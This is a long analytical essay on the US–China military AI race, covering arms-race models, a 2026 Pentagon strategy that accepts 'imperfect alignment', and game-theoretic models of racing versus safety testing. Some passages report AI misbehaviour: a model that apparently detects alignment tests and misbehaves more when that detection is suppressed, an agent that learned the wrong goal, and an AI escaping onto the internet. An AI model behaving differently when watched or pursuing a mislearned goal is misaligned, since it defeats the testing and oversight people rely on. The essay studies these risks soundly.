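Some people also benefit from alarm. Generals who want larger budgets and companies that sell drones have a reason to stress what the enemy might have. Analysts may lean the same way, because missing a real threat will probably hurt them more than exaggerating one. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article, claims that American executives and officials use the "China threat" to justify an unpopular AI industry. The article makes a plausible case that they have a motive to exaggerate, but they could still be right about China.

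Secrecy can also hide real progress. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would probably not have an atomic bomb until 1953, but the Soviets tested one in 1949. An agency surprised like this may overestimate the next threat as a precaution.

The best-known overestimate is the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. American intelligence forecast hundreds within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the belief by boasting about his missile factories, and John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961 American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United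 States was well ahead.

The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after correcting its estimate of the missile gap. Fear of the gap had encouraged the build-up, though it wasn't the only reason for it.

The newspaper Al Bayan, summarising an analysis in *The National Interest*, presents the missile gap as a lesson for AI rivalry. The comparison is good, except that satellites can't settle an argument about software as they could one about missiles. The same analysis describes how AI can create a false alarm. An AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned the report was false.

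### The security dilemma

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI better than "arms race". In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures make another feel threatened and respond in kind. This can happen even if military budgets grow slowly and neither side wants a war.

The PLA has requested software that finds American ships. Chinese planners may see finding those ships early as a way to protect their coast, while American planners see a threat to the fleet they would send to defend Taiwan. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States invest in deception and in ways to defeat Chinese sensors. They also treat China's rapid experiments as a reason for the Pentagon to buy technology faster. Following that advice may be sensible, but it would give Chinese planners a reason to speed up too.

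Some Chinese commentators describe the United States much as American officials describe China. Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Chinese think tank, accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). He added that China would never let any country dominate the technology.

Making a rival less secure isn't always a mistake. It may deter an attack, as the political scientist Charles Glaser, whom Scharre cites, has pointed out. It becomes a problem when the rival responds and both sides end up worse off. They may spend heavily without gaining an advantage, or they may make war itself worse. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered from gas, and neither side gained a significant advantage.

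### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who also pioneered weather forecasting, put this kind of reaction into equations between the world wars. Let x be one state's arms and y its rival's. Then

yearly change in x = r × y − c × x + f

The reaction rate r measures how strongly the state responds to its rival's arms, and the cost rate c measures how strongly the expense of its own arms holds it back. The grievance f is a fixed hostility that makes the state arm even if its rival has no weapons. The rival follows the same rule with x and y swapped.

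Suppose that both states have a grievance of 1, a cost rate of 0.5 and a reaction rate of 0.4. If each has 10 units of arms, fear of the rival adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 units a year and the grievance adds 1. Cost removes 0.5 × 10 = 5, so nothing changes. In general, two identical states settle at

f ÷ (c − r) = 1 ÷ (0.5 − 0.4) = 10

Now suppose that each state overestimates the other's arms by 20%. It reacts to 12 units when the rival has 10, which has the same effect as raising the reaction rate from 0.4 to 0.48. The same formula gives the level at which they settle for other errors:

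| Both sides overestimate by | Effective reaction rate | Arms settle at |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.44 | about 17 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 50 |
| 24% | 0.496 | 250 |
| 25% | 0.50 | no stable level |

At 25%, fear adds as many arms as cost removes, so the grievance raises arms by 1 unit every year. Above 25%, arms grow faster each year. A mistake about the rival is enough to produce the whole increase, even though neither state has become more hostile.

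The effect is much smaller if only one side is wrong. If one state overestimates by 20% and the other is accurate, they settle at about 17 and 15.5. One state alone would have to overestimate by about 56% before there was no stable level. The effect also builds slowly. If both states start at 10 and begin to overestimate by 20%, they reach only about 17 after ten years, which leaves time to correct the mistake.

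The effect in this example is large partly because the reaction rate is so close to the cost rate. If the reaction rate were 0.2, a 20% overestimate by both sides would raise arms only from about 3.3 to 3.8. Nobody has reliable values of these rates for the United States and China, so the model can show how overestimates might raise arms levels but can't predict by how much.

The states in Richardson's model also react automatically. He described his equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think. Real governments can look ahead, bargain, hide weapons, or stop competing if they decide they can't win. The model treats arms as a single quantity, so it leaves out improvements in quality, as well as allies and domestic politics.

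Richardson's equations leave out safety, which is their most important omission for military AI. Two states could settle at a low level of arms and still field badly tested software, or they could build huge arsenals and test them carefully. More fear may lead to less testing, as Scharre suggests, but that doesn't follow from the equations.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Officials also spread overestimates through their public statements. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. A government that thinks of AI as something to win may pay less attention to managing its risks and sharing its benefits. Its rivals may also believe the talk and speed up, starting a real race in which developers would be tempted to neglect safety.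 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted leaders to present AI as a shared project instead.

In Richardson's terms, alarming speeches could make each side overestimate the other's arms or increase its grievance against the other. An American official might exaggerate China's progress in a speech to persuade Congress to pay for drones. Chinese planners would hear the speech too, and might conclude that the United States was about to build a huge number of drones.

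Scharre gives similar advice, telling states to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" because such claims may encourage others to take shortcuts. He criticises Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief buyer, for writing in 2020 that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it". Opponents of military AI also warn of an arms race. In 2015, prominent AI researchers who wanted to prevent one wrote in an open letter that it was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons.

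A strong objection to the idea that better language would end the competition is that the rivalry is real, whatever anyone calls it. If American officials stopped talking about a race, the PLA would probably still want to find American ships, and the United States would still want to hide them. A government that played down the competition to avoid provoking its rival might also find itself unprepared.

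But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh need only the weaker claim that talk of a race makes a real rivalry faster or less careful. That is plausible but hard to test, because officials talk most about a race when they have other reasons to worry about a rival. A real rivalry also doesn't determine how much testing a state can do. A navy that expects China to improve its sensors has good reason to work on hiding its ships, but it can still test its own software before sending it to sea.

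## The argument for deploying despite the risk, premise by premise

A navy can test its software even in a race if its government thinks there is time. In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), which he signed on 9 January, Hegseth suggested that there is little time. The strategy is the clearest official statement of the arms-race argument. In it, he described the competition as an "AI arms race" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

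Hegseth backed this judgment with orders. The Pentagon's AI office must get new commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat that speed as a primary criterion. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must approach risk "as if we were at war". Seven showcase projects set the standard for speed. One of them develops AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

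Hegseth also told the department to eliminate "blockers". His list includes testing, data sharing, contracting, hiring and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. The wording is ambiguous, but he seems to have meant that testing itself gets in the way, rather than that something gets in the way of testing, because the list ends with other policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the strategy, interprets it the same way. In a speech that Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

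Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days was "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building up its testing. She also noted that Hegseth didn't mention compensating controls for the waivers. If the board waives a test, for example, nobody has to watch the system more closely once it is in use.

The strategy's call for rapid adoption of commercial models predates Hegseth's tenure. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the Biden administration's 2023 version also called for it, and the new strategy is the department's third in four years. The new one has much more specific plans and leaves out the ethical use of AI. It doesn't repeal the existing policy on human judgment over the use of force, so commanders may disagree about how the strategy and that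 policy fit together.

### What "imperfect alignment" means

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, points out that Hegseth didn't define "alignment". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office defines it in its lexicon as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". This definition is broader than the usual sense in AI safety, which covers only what developers and users intend.

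He may have meant something more political. His section on "responsible AI" is mostly about keeping out models with "ideological 'tuning'" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. In October 2026 the department gave its buyers contract templates for language models, which cover truthfulness and political neutrality, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. A model could meet both standards and still pursue the wrong goal.

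Hegseth may also have meant that offices needn't all agree before they act, since he uses "align" twice elsewhere in the strategy, both times to describe one policy agreeing with another. The technical reading is more natural in a passage about fielding AI, and the Navy later adopted the sentence in that sense. Even so, the sentence is weak evidence that Pentagon leaders have thought about losing control of an AI system and decided to accept the risk.

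CNAS argues that misalignment is worse than ordinary unreliability in several ways. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. It had passed every test during training, and a more capable version would only have gone right more efficiently. A targeting system could learn a wrong goal in the same way, and its users might not find out until a battle differed from the exercises.

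### The five premises

Hegseth gave his conclusion about the two risks but little of the reasoning. To justify deploying a risky system, the arms-race argument needs five premises:

1. The rival will deploy a similar system.
2. The rival's lead would be very costly.
3. Deploying prevents that cost.
4. Failure would cost less.
5. No safer course is available in time.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find similar assumptions behind the view that a state should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. In *Against racing to AGI*, they argue that racing isn't in any state's interest, even if many of the assumptions behind it are true.

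### Whether the rival will deploy

American planners have good reason to expect China to deploy military AI, since the PLA has published thousands of requests for it. China may also be able to put new models to military use sooner than the United States. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* claims that China can call on its technology companies at once, while the United States "has to pass a bill first". An expert quoted in the article says that a three-month lead in model quality can disappear quickly if the other side is better at using its models.

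The premise requires China to field a system of comparable power before the United States could finish testing its own. The PLA's published requests show interest in AI, but most were small and probably experimental, so they don't establish that China would do this.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense for a state whose opponent is certain to race. But they find such certainty implausible and add that a state's own behaviour affects what its opponent does. Hegseth's published strategy, for example, gives Chinese planners a reason to cut their own tests.

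### What a rival's lead would cost

Losing the race is most alarming if AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other state. If AGI could do most work, including research and weapons design, the first state to control it might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. A democracy that lost to a dictatorship might then lose its independence, and almost any risk of the system failing would look small by comparison.

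Most military AI offers no decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that without one, the losers can catch up later. Some earlier military technologies also fell short of expectations. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, recall that the US Army's chief of staff expected an "electronic battlefield" to transform the war in Vietnam, but the Viet Cong found fairly simple ways around it. After the Gulf War of 1991, manufacturers claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Government auditors found that the air forces had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs for each target destroyed.

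Even a valuable technology may not be worth rushing. Testing a system for another three months means having it three months later, which is usually far less harmful than never having it. Hegseth himself says the United States already leads its adversaries in adopting military AI. If so, a few months of testing might use up part of that lead without putting China ahead.

Some delays do matter that much. If a war starts during those three months, a state may lose ships that the new system would have saved, and it can't predict when a war will start.

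### What deploying would prevent

Deterrence is one way that deploying could prevent harm from a rival's lead. A government that expects to lose a war probably won't start it, so a powerful system might prevent a war without ever being used. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a student debate at Harvard in which the team defending American policy called being the first mover the most effective deterrent. The team argued that adopting an imperfect strategy now is better than waiting for a perfect one. Its opponents replied that speed alone doesn't make a country secure.

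The rival also has to believe that the system works. Software is hard to demonstrate, and an untested system may not convince even the people who have to use it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that operators who don't know how a model fails learn not to trust it and then bypass it. (Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety.) A state could then accept the risks of a rushed system without getting much of the benefit.

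Saving soldiers' lives is a more immediate reason to deploy. Hung Cao, the acting US Navy secretary, made fast learning in combat a central theme of the Navy's AI strategy in July 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), he wrote that naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies that year. If a fleet faces 200 missiles and its defences stop 95% of them, 10 get through. If new software raises that to 97%, only 6 do. Sailors killed by the other four missiles while the software is still in testing won't be counted as victims of an AI accident, but their deaths matter as much as those caused by faulty software.

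This argument doesn't depend on a race. The software would save those sailors whether or not Iran had any AI. The argument is a good reason to hurry missile defences but a poor one to hurry a chatbot that writes staff reports, and the 30-day rule covers both. Rushed software can also kill the soldiers it is meant to protect. CNAS gives the example of a timing error in a Patriot battery's software that kept the battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile in 1991. The missile killed 28 American soldiers.

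Adoption is also easier to measure than protection. Abou-Elias and Hartung complain that the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by whether the technology works. They overstate this slightly, since Hegseth also ordered measures of AI's effect on missions. But there is little available evidence that the technology is reliable. Kane and Chaudhry cite 2024 tests in which the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. They say nobody outside the programme knows whether Maven has caught up since.

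### What failure would cost

Many failures would do less harm than falling behind. An officer can correct a language model's bad summary, and a crew can replace a cheap drone. Hegseth's strategy is to learn from such failures, with feedback from troops within days and updates faster than the enemy can adapt. This is a sensible way to improve a tool whose mistakes are small and visible.

Deploying a system is a bad way to improve it when its mistakes are large or hidden. Kane and Chaudhry expect that in the first serious failure, a model will confidently misidentify a building, an operator trained to work fast will approve the strike, and nobody will have the records to establish whether the error was foreseeable. The department would learn little from such a failure.

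Test results may also be misleading if the model can detect that it is being tested. CNAS reports that on some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, up from less than 10% for the previous version. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, it misbehaved more often. Anthropic has since released newer models, but the result is still reason to doubt low estimates of the chance of failure. CNAS supports the Pentagon's sense of urgency, so its report can't be dismissed as an attempt to slow deployment.

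Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to harms that could come from AI that works. For example, a government might attack first if it believed that a rival's AI programme was about to produce a decisive advantage. This danger mainly concerns AGI, because better staff software is unlikely to provoke a war.

The premise that failure is the smaller risk needs an estimate of how likely failure is and how much harm it would do. Hegseth gave neither. His sentence also covers every system, from an office assistant to a network of agents that helps run a kill chain, so it could be right about all of them only by luck.

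### Whether a safer course is available in time

The Pentagon's complaint about the old approval process is legitimate. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, said security approval could take as long as two years, so models were out of date before anyone could use them, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the new strategy, agree that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. If the only choices were two years and 30 days, a reasonable official might well choose 30 days.

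But security approval, which establishes whether software endangers the network it runs on, is separate from testing whether the software is accurate enough to tell a missile launcher from a bread truck. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security approval with provisional permits and continuous monitoring, and keep an independent check on accuracy that nobody can waive. Stanley's office is already trying out AI agents that fill in the security paperwork, which could save months without dropping any tests.

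Agencies can also start some precautions while they are introducing a system. CNAS recommends that they have a team act as a model working against its operators, with the same access to email and code that the model would have, to test whether the safeguards would stop it. Agencies could buy from at least two developers and use one model to check another. These measures wouldn't catch everything, and two models trained in similar ways may share a flaw.

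A more awkward objection is that the Pentagon itself has made the safer course slower. Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025. By February 2026 that office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route for new weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. That same month, the division in charge of responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts, according to a Government Accountability Office audit reported in Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). By August the department had also missed its deadlines for setting up a place to test AI and a team to evaluate it, both of which Congress had authorised.

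The premise may be true for an official who has to decide next week and can't hire those people in time. It is a much weaker excuse for the department, which has known about the problem for years.

### Justifying a deployment and predicting one

The arms-race argument can be used to justify deploying a risky system or to predict that a state will deploy one. If the premises are false, the justification fails, but the prediction can still be correct if officials believe enough of the premises or follow orders from someone who does.

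Whether deployment is justified also depends on whose interests count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing benefits a state from the claim that it is morally right. A purely self-interested government may give little weight to foreign civilians killed by a targeting system, so deploying the system could be in its interest and still be wrong.

The prediction has been fairly accurate so far. The Navy's July strategy repeats Hegseth's judgment about imperfect alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The strategy also creates an "AI War Council" to approve wartime changes to deployment rules before anyone knows what the war or the software will be like. The Pentagon is already deploying AI at scale. Daily use of GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models, reportedly grew from 80,000 people in December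 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

The department's use of AI isn't clear evidence that officials will deploy something they know is seriously risky, because much of that use is office work. The department has also moved more slowly than ordered, and bureaucracy can delay bad decisions as effectively as good ones. Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the seven showcase projects. They also cite a survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting a security approval in under six months.

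### A rule for deploying

A government doesn't need to be certain of all five premises. A small chance of losing a war may matter more than a large chance of a minor accident, so the argument depends on both how likely each loss is and how bad it would be.

Let p be the chance that the system fails badly and H the harm if it does. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys. Let B be what the state gains if only it deploys, and L what it loses if only the rival does. If both deploy or both wait, neither has an advantage.

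Private harm falls on the deployer alone. A state that deploys then expects

(1 − q) × B − p × H

and a state that waits expects

−q × L

Deploying is better when the first amount is larger, which means

(1 − q) × B + q × L > p × H

This is Carlsmith's comparison between deploying and waiting, with the cost of waiting now dependent on the rival.

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of failure, so p = 0.05, and let H = 100, B = 2 and L = 20. The expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5. The left side is 2 × (1 − q) + 20 × q, or 2 + 18q, which exceeds 5 once q is more than 3 ÷ 18 = 1/6. The state would therefore lose on average by deploying if it were sure its rival would wait, but gain on average if the chance of the rival going ahead were more than one in six.

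In this example, a failure is five times as bad as falling behind, but the state still deploys because failure is unlikely. "Failure would cost less" is therefore true only of the expected cost, so the estimate of p matters as much as the estimate of H. If p is really 10%, the state should wait unless q is above about 44%. If p is 20% or more, it should wait even if the rival is certain to deploy.

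Overestimating the rival is just as dangerous. If q is really 10% but worried analysts put it at 30%, a state with this 5% system will deploy when waiting would have been better.

If a system saves lives whatever the rival does, the value of those lives adds a fixed amount to the left side. If that amount is more than 3, deploying the 5% system is better than waiting, even when the rival is certain to wait. The case for missile defence may therefore be sound even where the arms-race argument fails.

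The rule treats q as a fact about the rival that the state can't change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny this. If the rival is sure to copy any deployment, the state never gets the gain B, so it should deploy only if the chance that the rival goes first is above 1/4, rather than 1/6.

### When a failure harms both sides

Some failures would cause shared harm, meaning they would hurt the rival as well. An AI system that escaped onto the internet might damage both countries' networks, and a false alarm might start a war between them. Suppose that either side's failure does harm H to both, that a second failure adds no further harm, and that the two systems fail independently.

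If the rival waits, a state gains by deploying only when B is greater than p × H. With the same values as before, p must be below 0.02.

If the rival deploys, the state already faces a chance p of disaster. Its own system matters only if it fails when the rival's doesn't, which adds p × (1 − p) to that chance. Matching the rival therefore pays when

p × (1 − p) × H < L

With H = 100 and L = 20, p × (1 − p) has to be below 0.2. That is true when p is below about 0.28 or above about 0.72.

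| Chance of failure | Best choice if the rival waits | Best choice if the rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Deploy | Deploy |
| 0.02 to 0.28 | Wait | Deploy |
| 0.28 to 0.72 | Wait | Wait |
| Above 0.72 | Wait | Deploy |

When p is below 0.02, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by deploying, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual deployment. At p = 0.01, each expects to lose about 2 if both deploy and nothing if both wait, but a state that waits alone expects to lose 21. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that people who favour racing to AGI see the race as this kind of dilemma. They illustrate this view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each if nobody races, 2 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone.

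From 0.02 to about 0.28, it is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to hold back too. At p = 0.05, one state's results are:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0 | −25 |
| State deploys | −3 | −9.75 |

If both states are holding back, neither gains by deploying, since a state that deploys alone loses 3. But a state that waits while its rival deploys loses 25, so it should wait only if it thinks the chance that the rival will deploy is below about 16%. Waiting requires less trust in the rival when the system is more dangerous, because deploying it without need leads to a larger loss. The limit rises to about 42% at p = 0.1 and about 82% at p = 0.2.

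A state that underestimates p can mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides think p is 0.01 when it is really 0.1, each will think it should deploy whatever the other does. Each will then expect to lose about 2, when its expected loss is 19. Better tests could show both sides that each would gain by waiting if the other also waited.

If p is between about 0.28 and 0.72, neither state gains by deploying, even if the other already has. At p = 0.5, a second system would raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. This increases the state's expected loss from disaster by 25, which is more than the 20 it loses by falling behind.

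When p is above 0.72, matching is again the better choice, because the rival's system will probably cause a disaster anyway. At p = 0.8, a second system raises the chance of disaster only from 80% to 96%, an expected loss of 16. This is the least believable part of the model, because it assumes that a state still cares about falling behind after a disaster has struck both countries. If the lost lead mattered only when there was no disaster, matching would be the better choice only below p = 0.2.

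People often assume that a state will be more careful if a failure would hurt everyone. In this model, sharing the harm makes almost no difference to the decision at p = 0.05. The limit on q falls slightly, from 16.7% to 16.4%, because waiting no longer protects a state from its rival's failures. Shared harm encourages restraint in other ways:

- It is usually larger. If H were 1,000 instead of 100, neither side would gain by deploying at any p between about 0.02 and 0.98.
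- Provoking the rival is more expensive, because the state then has to live with the rival's failures too. If the rival is sure to copy, the state should deploy the 5% system only if it thinks the rival is more than 39% likely to go first.

The result also depends on the assumption that failures are independent. If both sides' systems had the same software flaw and failed together, a second system would add no danger. Matching the rival would then be the better choice at every value of p, which is a reason to worry if rival armies build on similar models.

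### The effect on the restraint claim

The arms-race argument most weakens the premise that waiting is less harmful than failure. Defenders of the restraint claim can usually assume that a company or hospital loses only time by waiting. A state that may face a rival's weapons must also count the expected loss from them, q × L, and in the example a one-in-six chance of facing them was enough to make the premise false.

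A strategy that counts testing delays as operational risks also weakens the premise that people who object can stop a deployment. A tester who asks for another three months is usually doing the job well, but the strategy treats the request as a risk, and a board can waive the test. The board can't waive a law, so Congress could still protect the tests it cares about most by writing them into statute.

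The premise that people see the risk before wide use is weakened indirectly, although nothing in the argument makes a danger harder to see. Thirty days may be too short to find one, especially if a system behaves well until conditions change.

The arms-race argument does little to weaken the premise about who bears the harm. But the prospect of bearing that harm will deter a state from deploying a risky system only if failure is likely enough, or bad enough, to outweigh the disadvantage of falling behind its rivals.

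## What models and experiments say about racing and safety

A government can lower the chance of failure by testing a system for longer, or raise it by skipping tests. The decision rule with p, q, B and L treated that chance as fixed. Race models describe how competition affects how much a government tests, a choice that Richardson's model of arms spending leaves out.

Many specialists believe that racing makes AI more dangerous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts estimated the harm from 24 kinds of risk. On average, they gave a 16.6% chance that, if nobody took extra precautions, competition between developers or states would lead to a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates are opinions, and they may draw heavily on a theory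 that many of the experts have read.

### Racing to the Precipice

The theory's best-known version comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
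4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. It doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. When µ is small, a team can beat a much more skilled rival by dropping its precautions.

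When two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, both settle at s = 0.5, and half of these races end in disaster. If both choose the same s, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that then lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth s more than losing, so this adds about 0.01 × s to the team's expected payoff. But its AI is also 0.01 more likely to fail in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety when s is above 0.5 and by adding safety when s is below 0.5. At 0.5, neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. With n teams, the general formula is s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

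If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of s = x ÷ 2 in this example. Even the most capable team possible chooses only 0.5, and weaker teams choose less because they would rarely win without giving up some safety. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster rises to 67%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. With capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, a leader that chooses s = 0.3 scores 0.4, which its rival can match only by taking no precautions. If the leader were any more careful, the rival could outscore it and still have some chance of success, which the rival prefers to losing. The leader therefore stays at 0.3, and the risk is 70%. With enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose s = 0.6, because the rival would gain as much from letting the leader win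 as from winning recklessly.

The formulas give these risks of disaster when one feature of the example changes at a time:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ of 4 instead of 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

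Extra teams usually add danger because each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from its own recklessness. The exception is when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. The winner of a large field is then likely to be very capable, and very capable teams can be careful and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, and a team that learns its rival is close knows that a small cut could decide the race.

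Much of the model's pessimism comes from its assumptions that every precaution slows a team down, the highest score always wins, and the race has a single finish line. These assumptions might suit a race for a decisive strategic advantage, but they suit targeting software less well. A navy that fields such software first hasn't won anything just by being first, and some tests make a weapon both safer and more accurate.

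### Races that luck can decide

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, if one state leads by d in performance, then

chance that it wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20.

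When m is low, cutting safety barely improves a state's chances of winning, so neither state has much reason to do it. Risk generally rises as the race becomes more decisive. A state that doesn't know whether an AI project will work may therefore take more care than one that thinks it is only a few months from success.

Information about a rival's capabilities can now either reduce or increase risk. If two states learn that they are far apart, both can relax, but if they learn that they are close, both cut safety. When enmity is high and small leads are decisive, the added danger in close races outweighs the added safety in uneven ones, as it did for Armstrong and colleagues. When luck matters more, states that know each other's capabilities run less risk than states that know only their own. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated, the change from one result to the other came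 at m = 6. It is still at least as safe for states to know no capabilities, including their own, as to know only their own.

Armed forces may be worse off than these results suggest, because both sides usually field their systems and either could cause the disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that each state takes less care in this situation, since its precautions remove only part of the danger but slow its progress just as much. If neither state knows either side's capabilities, enmity is at its maximum, and both states' precautions matter equally, each may take only half as much care as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered.

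Their historical examples are weaker than the mathematics. They cite the missile gap as a case of a state that thought it was behind and took more risk. The United States built missiles quickly, but that doesn't show that it made them less safe.

### Rivals that are behind but still have a chance

In both of these models, states make a single choice about safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, lets them wait. Two states gradually learn about a technology that becomes safe once they understand it fully, and any disaster it causes hurts both. Until they do understand it, each can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off.

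A simplified example shows why a state that is behind can be dangerous. Suppose it will certainly lose unless it deploys now, and that deploying gives it a 30% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If a disaster costs 1 and losing costs e, deploying is better when

e > 0.11 ÷ (0.30 + 0.11), or about 0.27

If the rival's chance of winning were only 2%, e would have to be above about 0.85 for it to gamble. A bitter rival will therefore gamble if it has a reasonable chance of winning, but will usually give up if it has almost none.

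A state that is behind and willing to gamble on a risky system becomes more careful as it catches up. It understands the same version of the system better, so the risk of deploying it might be 1% instead of 11%, and the state has a better chance of winning later if it waits. Stafford and colleagues therefore found that a close race is safer than a clear lead when enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, but less safe when enmity is moderate or that state is weak.

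Armstrong and colleagues reached a different answer because the trailing team in their model can't win by luck. When the gap is large, that team has no chance of winning, so the leader can be careful. Their model also treats catching up as a gain in capability alone, whereas in the model by Stafford and colleagues it brings knowledge of how to use the technology safely.

For military AI, whether a state becomes more or less cautious as it catches up probably depends on the system. Badly tested targeting software could still find enough ships to win an opening battle, so a state that is behind has a reason to risk using it. But an army may not learn how to control a much more general system from using targeting software, in which case catching up would make the state less cautious.

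Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both become much more cautious. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would start using a version they had been avoiding. Larger improvements do reduce the danger. Stafford and colleagues report the same patterns when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

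In these models, greater enmity never makes a race safer and often makes it more dangerous. Two states that would mind losing only a little may take few risks even in a close race, so the theory doesn't imply that all competition leads to recklessness.

### The July 2026 experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how real people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and 340 completed the task. Participants played in pairs as companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. A game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

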